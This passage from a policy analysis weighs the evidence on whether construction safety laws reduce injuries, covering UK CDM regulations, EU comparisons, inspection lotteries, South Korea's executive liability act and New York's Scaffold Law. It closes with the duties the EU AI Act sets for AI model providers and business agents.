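Suppose 100 people die in the year before a law and 80 in the year after. To credit the law with saving 20 lives, a researcher has to show that about 100 would have died without it. The best method is to compare sites covered by the law with similar sites outside it over the same years. A recession or a better type of scaffold would affect both groups, so the comparison helps separate the law's effect from other changes. CDM applied to the whole country at once, so British researchers have no similar sites outside the law and can only look at other industries or countries.

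They also need figures from several years before the law. If deaths were already falling by a tenth each year, they would drop from 100 to 81 in two years even without a change in the law.

Comparing injury counts over time also requires the rules for reporting accidents to stay the same. Reported major injuries to British construction workers rose 64%, from 2,477 in 1995–96 to 4,054 in 1996–97, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. New reporting requirements took effect in 1996, so the rise does not mean that sites became 64% more dangerous, and the minister warned against comparing figures from before and after the change. Because the change came a year after CDM began, injury counts are of little use for judging its early effects.

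Deaths are harder to leave unreported, but they are few enough for chance to affect the count. If a country averages 80 deaths a year, chance alone will often move the annual count up or down by about nine. Even a comparison of the five years before a law with the five years after could show a difference of up to about 14% when the underlying risk had not changed.

### Deaths on British sites

The counts below include employees and self-employed workers, and each year runs from April to March. The counts for the 1980s and 1990s come from ministers' answers to Parliament: Hansard's *Deaths building sites*, Hansard (1996) and the 2004 answer.

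| Year | Workers killed | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Stage of CDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 154 | – | |
| 1990–91 | 124 | Employees 9.3, self-employed 3.9 | |
| 1992–93 | 95 | Employees 8.0, self-employed 4.0 | |
| 1994–95 | 83 | – | Last year before CDM |
| 1995–96 | 79 | – | First full year |
| 1998–99 | 65 | – | |
| 2000–01 | 105 | – | |
| 2002–03 | 71 | – | |
| 2007–08 | 72 | – | First year of the 2007 version |
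| 2008–09 | 52 | 2.5 | |
| 2009–10 | 42 | 2.2 | |
| 2015–16 | 43 | 1.94 | First year of the 2015 version |
| 2019–20 | 40 | 1.74 | |
| 2023–24 | 51 | – | |
| 2024–25 | 35 | – | |
| 2025–26 | 25 (provisional) | 1.23 | |

Construction deaths fell by 46% in the five years before CDM took effect. In the five years after, they averaged 79 a year, only slightly below the last annual figure before CDM, and in 2000–01 they rose to 105.

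Some of the early fall probably happened because fewer people were at work. Between 1990–91 and 1992–93, the number of deaths fell by 23%, but the death rate for employees fell by only 14% (Hansard, 1994). But in April 1994, almost a year before CDM took effect, a minister told Parliament that the latest rate for employees was the lowest on record (Hansard, 1994).

Even the direction of the change in CDM's first year depends on which count is used for the year before. The 1995–96 count of 79 is a rise from the government's provisional count of 74 for 1994–95, but a fall from the later count of 83.

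The figures may have stayed flat partly because many firms were not doing what CDM required. The National Audit Office's *Improving health and safety in the construction industry* (2004), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, found that many designers did not know their responsibilities under the 1994 version, and some believed they had none, nine years after the law took effect. The early death counts are therefore weak evidence of how well named duties work when people carry them out.

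Deaths fell under the 2007 version, from 72 in its first year, as the trade magazine Building reported, to 42 two years later. This makes it look more successful, but builders also had less work in those years because of the financial crisis. Between 2008–09 and 2009–10, the number of deaths fell by 19% and the death rate by 12%, according to The Construction Index. A slump can lower the rate as well as the number, because firms take on fewer inexperienced people. A report for HSE by Davies and Jones (2006) examined recruitment, redundancy and workers' effort as links between the business cycle and injuries.

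The rate changed little around the 2015 version. It averaged 2.04 over the five years to 2015–16 (HSE, *Statistics on fatal injuries in the workplace in Great Britain 2016*, 2016) and 1.92 over the five years to 2024–25. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) describes a long decline that shows signs of flattening.

Deaths then fell by about half, from 51 in 2023–24 to 25 in 2025–26, as Clark (2026) reported in *Construction deaths halve in two years*. No new version of CDM took effect in that time. The latest five years averaged 37 deaths a year, and at that level chance will often move the count by six and occasionally by twelve. It will take several more years of figures to show whether sites have become much safer.

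Other industries provide a rough comparison. Deaths at work across all industries, including construction, fell from 495 in 1981 to 126 in 2025–26 (HSE, 2026). If CDM had made a large difference, construction should have caught up with the rest. The National Audit Office found that construction's death rate was at least four times the all-industry average throughout the decade to 2003. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts it at around five times the average for the latest five years.

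This comparison may be unfair to construction. The all-industry rate falls when people move from factories to offices, even if no workplace becomes safer. Construction may therefore have needed real improvements just to keep pace with the average. Even so, a CDM effect is hard to find in these figures, and any effect was too small to change construction's position relative to the average.

### What firms told HSE's researchers

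HSE paid for several studies of CDM, which relied mainly on asking the people who had to follow it. One of them, *Improving the effectiveness of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 1994* (RR538), drew on 25 structured interviews, three workshops and a review of trade literature. Its purpose was to record what the industry thought of the 1994 version and to choose indicators for judging the next one, not to measure the effect of CDM on accidents.

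To give later researchers a baseline, HSE's large survey, *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, recorded costs and attitudes before the rules changed. It found that complying with the 1994 version accounted for no more than 2% of project costs.

RR845, the pilot evaluation of the 2007 Regulations, found evidence that they had met three of their objectives and partly met two. On balance, respondents rated the benefits as moderate and the costs as moderate or lower. All the contractors reported extra costs, though some clients, designers and principal contractors reported none. According to HSE's *Evaluation of Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, some respondents doubted that the new version had reduced bureaucracy, brought teams together, improved the flow of information or led to better competence checks. A coordinator is supposed to achieve several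 of these things.

The main evaluation, RR920, combined figures and interviews from several parts of the industry. HSE's *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* concludes that the 2007 regulations had gone "a long way to meeting its objectives" and that design, management and site practices had improved between 2006 and 2010. Construction Law's *CDM is money well spent* makes clear that this improvement was the respondents' opinion. HRreview's *CDM Regs require clearer ACoP says construction sector* reports that respondents were far more positive about the 2007 regulations than about the previous version, though many worried about how people interpreted them.

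Opinions like these are useful evidence about coordination, because a contractor knows whether the designer warned it about a fragile roof and whether the site plan arrived before work began. But it does not know how many falls the warning prevented, and it cannot easily tell whether practices improved because of CDM or because large clients had started demanding more from everyone they hired.

The 2015 version abolished the role of CDM co-ordinator despite favourable opinions. The evaluations could have tested respondents' impressions against events by following a set of projects and recording when each co-ordinator joined and what changed in the design.

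HSE has reviewed the 2015 version twice. The first review, published in September 2020, recommended keeping the Regulations. According to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*, the second concluded that they were still fit for purpose and that the duty-holder roles had helped coordination, but found that gaps in compliance remained. A regulator can judge whether its own rules are workable by reviewing them, but measuring how many accidents they prevent takes a different kind of study.

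### Fifteen countries

EU countries wrote the Directive into national law at different times between 1994 and 1999, so for some years researchers can compare countries with the coordinator roles and countries without them. *Prevention through design* (Martínez Aires, Rubio Gámez and Gibb, 2010) collected construction accident rates from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, for the 15 countries that were members before 2004. The rates cover accidents that kept someone off work for more than three days.

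| Country | Year of national law | Accidents per 100,000 workers at the start | In 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1996 | 9,061 | 3,112 | −65.7% |
| Belgium | 1999 | 9,508 | 5,510 | −42.0% |
| Portugal | 1995 | 11,892 | 7,311 | −38.5% |
| Germany | 1998 | 9,810 | 6,136 | −37.5% |
| Italy | 1996 | 6,459 | 4,557 | −29.4% |
| Austria | 1999 | 6,311 | 4,671 | −26.0% |
| France | 1994 | 12,248 | 9,712 | −20.7% |
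| United Kingdom | 1995 | 2,885 | 2,382 | −17.4% |
| Spain | 1997 | 12,870 | 11,166 | −13.2% |
| Netherlands | 1994 | 2,650 | 2,346 | −11.5% |
| Luxembourg | 1994 | 8,667 | 8,373 | −3.4% |
| Finland | 1994 | 6,454 | 6,549 | +1.5% |
| Denmark | 1994 | 3,904 | 4,264 | +9.2% |
| Sweden | 1995 | 1,237 | 1,751 | +41.6% |
| Ireland | 1995 | 1,337 | 2,560 | +91.5% |

The starting figure is for the year of the law, or for 1995 if the law came earlier. The last Dutch figure is for 2004, because the Netherlands changed how it counts in 2005.

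The construction accident rate fell in 11 of the 15 countries, by an average of 28%. But Martínez Aires and colleagues conclude they have no evidence that the Directive itself succeeded, because so many other things changed over the same years.

The levels in the table are also hard to believe. French builders seem to have been nine times as likely as Irish ones to have an accident. The ten countries whose figures came mainly from insurance claims all had rates above 6,000 in 1995, while Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which collected their figures in other ways, all had rates below 4,000. People have more reason to report an accident when they need the report to claim insurance.

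Comparing each country only with its own past avoids some of this problem if the country keeps counting in the same way, which Ireland and Sweden did not. Irish officials told the researchers that they had changed how they recorded accidents, and that a building boom had brought many inexperienced workers into the industry. Swedish officials said that new forms and definitions had caused the initial rise there.

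The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. Britain's rate fell by 17% between 1995 and 2005, but most of that fall came in the first year. Between 1996 and 2005, the rate fell by only 7%.

For countries that adopted the law late, the data include a few earlier years. Austria's rate fell by 43% in the four years before its law and by 26% in the six years after, while Belgium's fell by 9% and 42% over the corresponding periods. A researcher who studied only Belgium might credit the law, but Austria's rate was already falling before the law and fell more slowly afterwards. In Spain the rate rose for two years after the law and did not fall below its starting level until 2004.

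Belgium's rate also fell by more than that of France, which had adopted the Directive five years earlier and saw a fall of 15% between 1999 and 2005. We would expect this difference if the law helped. But the rate halved over the same period in Greece, which already had its law, so other changes must have been able to produce falls just as large.

An interrupted time series is a more formal version of these comparisons. It estimates the level and slope of the accident rate before a law, projects them forward and measures how far later figures depart from the projection. The result can be hard to interpret, as it is for Italy. The Italian rate was 6,494 in 1995, 6,459 in 1996, when the law was passed, and 6,450 in 2000. It then fell to 4,557 by 2005. The law might have taken four years to affect building sites, or something else might have started to reduce accidents around 2001. A few yearly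 figures are not enough to tell which, but monthly figures from before and after the law, together with those for an industry it didn't cover, could help.

In a 2018 Cochrane review, a systematic survey of earlier research, Henk van der Molen and colleagues combined studies of this type, pooling nine interrupted time series on safety regulations in construction. The results differed so much that the reviewers could not say whether regulation reduced injuries.

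The law also differed between countries. Most appointed a separate coordinator for the building stage, but Britain gave that job to the principal contractor. Belgium required its coordinators to take 80 to 150 hours of training or pass an exam, while the Netherlands required no particular training. The figures do not clearly show whether better-trained coordinators prevent more accidents. Greece, which had the largest fall, accepted the qualifications that the project's designer already had.

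Martínez-Aires, López-Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Occupational risk prevention in the European Union construction sector*, examined the Directive thirty years after its publication. They found that the industry still had high accident rates and that the Directive's vague definitions had caused difficulties. Managing safety in the early stages of a project remained a "persistent challenge".

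### Sweden's second attempt

In 2006 the European Commission criticised Sweden for not making clear who was responsible for coordinating safety during planning and building. Sweden added the missing roles to its regulations in 2009. *A Post-Analysis of the Introduction of the EU Directive 92/57/EEC* (2022), by researchers at Luleå University of Technology, examines what happened after this change.

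The Luleå team used employers' reports of every accident between 2009 and 2016 that led to at least one day off work. Earlier research had mostly treated construction as a single industry. The team divided the industry's largest trade, construction and civil engineering, into twelve subtrades, because clearer roles might matter most on big projects with long chains of subcontractors.

Accident rates rose in nine of the twelve types of construction work and fell in plastering, road building and water projects. The rate rose from 4.01 to 22.61 per 1,000 employees in railway construction and from 4.91 to 24.39 in bridges and tunnels, the kinds of project where coordination should have helped most.

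Sweden changed how it collected the reports during the same period. From December 2011 employers could report accidents online instead of posting a paper form. In April 2012 injured workers began receiving compensation from their first day of absence, which gave them a reason to report minor injuries. Short absences then became more common than long ones in several subtrades. In demolition the overall rate rose slightly, but absences of more than 14 days fell from 10.77 to 4.77 per 1,000 employees. Serious injuries there may have become rarer while people reported more minor ones.

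Six of the subtrades were also small, with around 2,000 employees or fewer. In a group of 2,000, ten extra reports raise the rate by 5 per 1,000.

Reported accidents did not fall across the trade after Sweden clarified the roles, but the study cannot show whether the roles failed. Its subtrade figures begin in 2009, the year of the change, so nobody can tell whether the rates were already rising or would have risen faster under the old rules. At one point the paper calls the increase "a consequence of the regulatory change", which its data cannot establish. The new reporting system, which the paper also discusses, is a more likely explanation for at least part of the rise.

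A follow-up could add the years before 2009 and count only long absences, which the new forms and payments should have affected less. It could also compare projects that had several contractors, and therefore needed a coordinator, with projects that had only one contractor.

### Accidents traced back to design

Other researchers have examined individual accidents to see whether a different design would have prevented them. Their work is relevant to the Directive's claim that poor design and planning contribute to many accidents.

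Roger Haslam and colleagues investigated 100 construction accidents for RR156, a report that HSE published in 2003. They interviewed people involved and traced the causes back to the firms that had designed or supplied things for the site. They judged that a design change could have reduced the risk in up to half of the cases. Michael Behm, an American safety researcher, reached a similar figure in 2005, when he used official reports on 224 construction deaths and linked 42% of them to design.

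These studies help explain why a law might give duties to people who never visit the site. But each classification is a judgement made after the accident. A reviewer who knows that a man fell through a rooflight can easily think of a stronger one, whereas the architect had to choose among hundreds of details years earlier without knowing which would matter. Some safer choices also create new dangers; heavier panels, for example, are harder to lift. A group of experts later reviewed a sample of Behm's cases and agreed with most of the classifications, but not all.

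The accidents behind these percentages can also have other causes. The fall through a skylight in Keighley could count as a design accident, because the skylight was fragile and almost invisible. It could equally count as two contractors' failure to plan the work, which is how HSE prosecuted it. So even if design played a part in 42% of deaths, better design would not necessarily have prevented all of those deaths.

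Even if design contributes to accidents, a legal duty may not change designs. Suppose design does contribute to 42% of deaths, and a duty on designers removes the hazard in one in ten of those cases. In a country with 80 construction deaths a year, the duty would save about three lives annually. That would be worthwhile, but the yearly totals would not reveal it, because chance alone often moves the count by nine. Some of the benefit would also come decades later, for example when repair workers climbed onto a roof that an architect had made safe to walk on.

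## What made safety duties work elsewhere?

National accident totals are a poor test of a law that applies to every building site at once. Inspections are easier to study because a regulator can visit only some of the firms under the same duty, which allows them to be compared with the rest. There is fairly good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, some evidence for detailed technical rules, and much less for prison sentences, strict liability for building owners or safety cases.

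### Inspections chosen by lottery

Regulators often inspect firms that have just had an accident, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries. Suppose a factory that averages five injuries a year has ten in a bad year, and an inspector visits. The next year it has five again, but the number would probably have fallen without the visit.

California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others from the same industries and regions. The study counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make safety seem to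 get worse after a visit.

Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied, and inspected firms showed no sign of losing jobs or sales. Inspected and uninspected firms had the same legal duties throughout, so the study measures what inspections add to an existing duty.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms for inspection, so they had to find similar firms themselves. Some of those firms may have been on the list but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". Levine (2012) also told a congressional hearing that the method could not show how the threat of inspection affects firms that are not inspected.

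The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a real lottery. The sample was 13,251 workplaces outside construction with very high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that the workplaces OSHA drew had 3% fewer injuries requiring time off over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong.

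Comparing the workplaces drawn in the lottery with the others also understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it drew and, within three years, 24% of the others. The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% fall. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what firms spent on repairs.

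Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that a visit would help most. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Either method needs injury records from workplaces that no inspector has visited yet.

### Do fines matter?

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) screened almost 12,000 publications and kept 43 studies. It found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. In EHS Today's *Study* (2016), the president of the institute that ran the review says penalties after an inspection work much better than the mere possibility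 of inspection.

*Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a Cochrane review, concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, that the effect of fines is uncertain, and that the evidence is of low or very low quality.

One reason to share this caution is that inspectors fine the firms where they find violations. A firm with an unguarded saw has more room to improve than a firm with a guard on every machine, so injuries could fall more after inspections with fines even if the fines had no effect. The American lotteries do not settle whether fines reduce injuries, because they assigned only the inspections at random. A regulator could test this by randomly varying the size of fines among firms with similar violations, though the firms that paid more might reasonably object.

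The evidence is thinner for construction alone. *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers* (van der Molen, Basnet and colleagues, 2018), the Cochrane review that did not establish whether regulation helped, found only 17 usable studies of any kind. New regulations had an average effect of −0.33 in the first year, on a scale where negative numbers mean fewer injuries. The plausible range, −2.08 to 1.41, includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The only study of construction inspections was just as inconclusive.

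Some measures within firms had better results. A safety campaign at one company had an effect of −1.82 in the first year, while a region-wide campaign had no clear effect. Firms that received subsidies for safer scaffolds had 3.89 times the fall injuries of other firms before the subsidies and 0.93 times afterwards, but firms with such bad records often improve anyway. The reviewers rated the evidence for every measure as very low quality.

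### The American trench rule

An unsupported trench can collapse and bury a worker within seconds. In 1989 OSHA replaced an ambiguous trench standard with one that specifies both the precautions and who checks them. It took effect in January 1990. In most trenches at least five feet deep, the employer must slope the walls back, support them or put a protective box around the workers. A "competent person" with the authority to stop the work must also inspect the trench every day.

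*Impact of the OSHA Trench and Excavation Standard on Fatal Injury* (Suruda, Whitaker and colleagues, 2002) examined 522 deaths from cave-ins in 47 states between 1984 and 1995. The annual death rate fell from 13.5 per million construction workers before the new rule to 6.8 afterwards. Over the whole period, the yearly number of cave-in deaths fell by 66%, compared with 27% for other construction deaths that OSHA investigated. The difference suggests that something specific to trenches had changed.

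The rule may not have been the only cause. OSHA had begun a special programme of trench inspections in September 1985, more than four years before the rule, and the study cannot separate their effects. Its figures by firm size provide a clue, because OSHA exempted construction firms with fewer than 11 employees from routine inspections.

| Employees in the firm | Cave-in deaths per million workers a year, 1984–89 | 1990–95 | Change |
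|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 22.1 | 10.3 | −53% |
| 5–9 | 12.9 | 9.1 | −29% |
| 10–19 | 13.8 | 12.2 | −11% |
| 20–49 | 13.4 | 6.0 | −55% |
| 50–99 | 15.5 | 6.7 | −57% |
| 100 or more | 6.7 | 2.2 | −67% |

The rate fell by half in the smallest firms, which had little reason to expect a routine inspection, so inspections are unlikely to explain the whole drop. The largest firms improved most, as we would expect if inspections helped too. But firms with 10 to 19 employees improved least, and neither explanation accounts for that.

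In its later review of the rule, OSHA reported a smaller drop, from an estimated 90 deaths a year before 1989 to about 70 afterwards. Construction activity grew by 20% over the same period, so deaths fell by about 35% relative to the amount of building. The average number of construction labourers killed in trench collapses later rose under the same rule, from 8.5 a year between 2011 and 2014 to 14.5 a year in 2015 and 2016.

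### Prison for chief executives in South Korea

A warehouse fire in South Korea killed 40 people in 2008. The owner and the builder received little or no punishment, because the dead had worked for contractors and subcontractors. Public anger over cases like this led to the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which can punish the people who run the business in control of the site, even when the victim worked for another firm.

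The Act requires the person in overall charge of a business, usually the chief executive, to set up a safety management system with enough staff and money. The duty extends to contractors' workers if the business actually controls the place or equipment involved. If a breach causes a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won, and victims can claim up to five times their losses if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent.

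The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It was extended to smaller businesses in January 2024, but its workplace duties do not apply to private firms with fewer than five employees.

The full-year figures below count deaths among workers covered by accident insurance. The figures up to 2021 come from Kang's *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022), and the later ones from the labour ministry. The nine-month figures come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) and count only deaths that the ministry investigated, so they are not comparable with the full-year figures.

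| Year | Insured workers killed | Deaths per 100,000 insured workers | Investigated deaths, January–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,476 | 15.6 | – |
| 2014 | 992 | 5.8 | – |
| 2021 | 828 | 4.3 | – |
| 2022 | 874 | 4.3 | 510 |
| 2023 | 812 | 3.9 | 459 |
| 2024 | 827 | 3.9 | 443 |
| 2025 | – | – | 457 |
| 2026 | – | – | 366 |

The death rate had been falling for two decades before the Act. Between 2014 and 2021 it fell by about 4% a year. At that pace it would have reached 3.8 by 2024, slightly below the actual figure, so the totals show no extra improvement in the Act's first three years.

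Investigated deaths then fell by 20% in 2026, with the largest drop in construction. Xinhua attributes this to stricter government inspections and greater efforts by firms. The timing fits inspections better than the Act, which was in its fifth year. A slump in building work may also have contributed. Deaths fell by similar proportions in workplaces with more and fewer than 50 employees, but the Act covered most of both groups by then, so comparing them does not isolate its effect.

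The Act took effect in phases, which allowed a better test. Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, used national figures from 2017 onwards to compare businesses that the Act covered in 2022 and 2023 with those it did not yet cover. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Occupational disease fell in construction, which is surprising so soon after a new law because many such diseases take years to develop. Two years is a short time to detect a change in deaths, and small firms may have started preparing before their deadline, which would hide some of the benefit.

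Executives may also have come to expect mild sentences. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports on 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026. One went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. The Korean figures are therefore weak evidence of what a realistic prospect of prison would achieve.

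Harsher sentences might not be enough either. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use a mathematical model to show that making executives more responsible does not guarantee fewer accidents, because accidents also depend on how much control executives have over workers. An executive can pay for harnesses, for example, but may have little influence over whether a subcontractor's crew wears them.

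In October 2026 South Korea's parliament added a financial penalty for firms with frequent workplace deaths. The government will be able to fine them up to 5% of their operating profit, according to *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?* (최, 2026). Unlike a fixed maximum, this limit rises with a firm's profits, but a firm with an operating loss has no profit on which to base the fine.

### New York's Scaffold Law

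New York holds building owners accountable through compensation claims instead of criminal trials. Section 240 of its Labor Law, known as the Scaffold Law, has since 1885 required owners and contractors to provide equipment that protects workers from falls and falling objects. If missing or inadequate equipment helped cause an injury, they must pay in full, even if they had no control over the work and the worker was also careless. The worker loses only if their own conduct was the sole cause. Owners of one- and two-family houses are exempt unless they direct or control the work.

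Workers generally cannot sue their own employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right. An injured roofer hired by a subcontractor therefore sues the owner or the general contractor, who may try to recover the money from the subcontractor. Supporters say this gives the richest parties on a project a reason to insist on guard rails. Opponents say it raises insurance costs and weakens workers' reasons to be careful, much as full compensation would for the cyclists in Shavell's example. But even fully compensated workers would have a reason to be careful, because a fall from a scaffold can kill them.

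The Rockefeller Institute of Government, a research institute at the State University of New York, published the best-known study in 2014. It concluded that the law was associated with more injuries. The Lawsuit Reform Alliance of New York, a group campaigning to change the law, had paid more than $80,000 for the work through an affiliate. The institute later distanced itself from the analysis of injuries.

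Part of the argument rested on Illinois, which repealed a similar law in 1995 and then saw construction injuries fall. Critics replied that injuries were falling across the country at the time. One critic was the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group allied with labour unions. Its 2013 report had found that Latino and immigrant workers made up a disproportionate share of those killed in falls in New York. This finding is a reason to care about fall protection, but it does not show that the Scaffold Law provides it.

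Neither side has good evidence about injuries. Any comparison between the one state that has the law and the one that gave it up would also reflect differences in building height, enforcement and the amount of construction. The exemption for small houses might allow a better test. Researchers could compare falls during repairs to two-family houses, which are usually exempt, with falls during repairs to three-family houses, which are not. The buildings are similar, so a large gap would be hard to explain by anything other than the law.

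### Offshore safety cases

Britain's offshore safety-case rules took effect in 1993, five years after the Piper Alpha disaster. No British platform has had an accident on that scale since, but such disasters are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the rules worked. Even if the rules had changed nothing and such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 27% chance of seeing none in the 33 years since the rules took effect.

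Oil and gas leaks are more common than explosions, which often begin with a leak. Reported leaks have fallen substantially since the 1990s, but the regulator's database begins in October 1992, only months before the rules took effect, so there is almost no earlier record for comparison.

Other changes happened around the same time. New rules in 1989 required emergency valves on pipelines, and in 1991 the government moved offshore safety from its energy department to HSE. The energy department had also been responsible for promoting oil production, so the move may have led to tougher inspections whether or not operators wrote safety cases. Production has also fallen since about 2000, which probably reduced the number of leaks.

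### Subcontracting and injuries

Laws that make owners or executives responsible for the safety of contractors' workers are based on the assumption that long chains of firms are dangerous. Many studies support this. In 2001, Michael Quinlan, Claire Mayhew and Philip Bohle reviewed 93 studies of insecure work, including subcontracting and agency work, and found that 76 linked it to worse health and safety. Their explanations include pressure to finish quickly when pay depends on output, and confusion when workers from several firms share a site.

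*One Death is too Many* (Donaghy, 2009), a British government inquiry into construction deaths, reached a similar view. Donaghy wrote that workers further down the chain were less secure and less satisfied with how their sites managed safety. The inquiry called for explicit safety duties on company directors, but it did not measure how injury rates differed between levels of the chain.

A raw comparison of injuries can make subcontracting look more dangerous than it is, because firms often hire specialists for their most dangerous work. Workers who clean the outside of an office tower fall more often than the clerks inside, whoever employs them. Poor records can also distort the comparison. Muzaffar and colleagues reported in 2013 that injuries to contractors' workers in American mines were almost three times as likely to be fatal as injuries to the mine operators' own employees. This may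 be because contractors do more dangerous work, but they may also leave more minor injuries unreported, which would make a larger share of their recorded injuries fatal.

Large firms in the trench study could have improved their own figures by passing trench work to smaller ones, but Suruda and colleagues thought this unlikely because death rates fell at both large and small firms. A stronger study of subcontracting would compare people doing the same job on similar sites, some employed directly and some through a chain of firms.

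### Physical safeguards and paper duties

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures and found that physical safeguards reduced injuries more than training or persuasion did, particularly when the safeguards worked without anyone deciding to use them. For example, a guard rail protects a roofer who has forgotten about the edge, whereas a harness works only if the roofer puts it on. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is like the guard rail, while a written instruction telling an agent not to delete data is more like the harness, because it works only if the agent follows it.

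Dyreborg and colleagues also found that laws reduce accidents, though by less, and that enforcement has smaller but more consistent effects. A small effect can still matter across a whole country. If a country's workplaces had 200,000 injuries a year, inspections that prevented 5% of them would prevent 10,000.

Dyreborg and colleagues judged regulation more favourably than the Cochrane review of construction did, partly because the two reviews treated evidence differently. Many studies of laws follow accident rates over time without a comparison group. Dyreborg and colleagues assessed how well each of these studies justified its method rather than setting strict entry requirements. The Cochrane reviewers re-analysed the figures in a standard way and combined them, although the results varied enormously. Their average is a poor guide to how well any particular law works, since a rule on how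 to support a trench may work when a rule on appointing a coordinator does not.

The American inspection studies are more rigorous but narrower in scope. They cover only firms that already had legal duties and that inspectors could cite for violations. They do not show how well inspections would work if several firms could each deny that a duty was theirs.

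## Which safety duties does the law already place on AI companies and their customers?

As of December 2026, the most specific legal duties for AI fall on the companies that train the largest models. From December 2027, the European Union will add duties for firms that build or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. An integrator that builds an ordinary business agent on someone else's model often has no AI-specific duty to make the agent safe, although data, consumer and workplace laws may apply.

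### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems, which are finished products that people can use. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act does not treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

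Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and give firms that build on them enough information to understand their abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. When deciding whether a model belongs in the group, the Commission can also consider how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. Providers of these models must consider how the models might behave as agents, rather than leave that question entirely to the integrator.

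A voluntary code of practice describes how model providers can meet these duties. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, the code requires a provider to assign its own people four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is similar to naming duty holders on a building site, except that everyone named works for the same firm.

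The Act's main duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a company that develops a tool for screening CVs and a bank that uses it. The company, as the provider, must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, test it, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions, and complete a formal assessment before selling it. The bank, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk.

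These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them shortly before they were due to start, as the National Law Review reports. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit checks | 2 December 2027 |
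| High-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The Commission has not yet explained some of the duties in detail. A timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy research group, lists forthcoming guidelines on providers' systems for managing risk and quality.

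### Whether an ordinary business agent is covered

An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or a safety component in one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes education, employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Some minor tasks are exempt. An agent that writes software, books travel or answers questions about deliveries will usually be outside both groups, even if it can delete a company's records.

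The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition is hard to apply to a general agent, which may be sold mainly on its ability to do almost any office job. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treats a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

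Suppose a company sells a "digital employee for every department" and its advertisement shows the agent sorting job applications. The company could not avoid the high-risk duties just by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service. William Fry, an Irish law firm, sees this as a warning to firms that sell general-purpose assistants to businesses.

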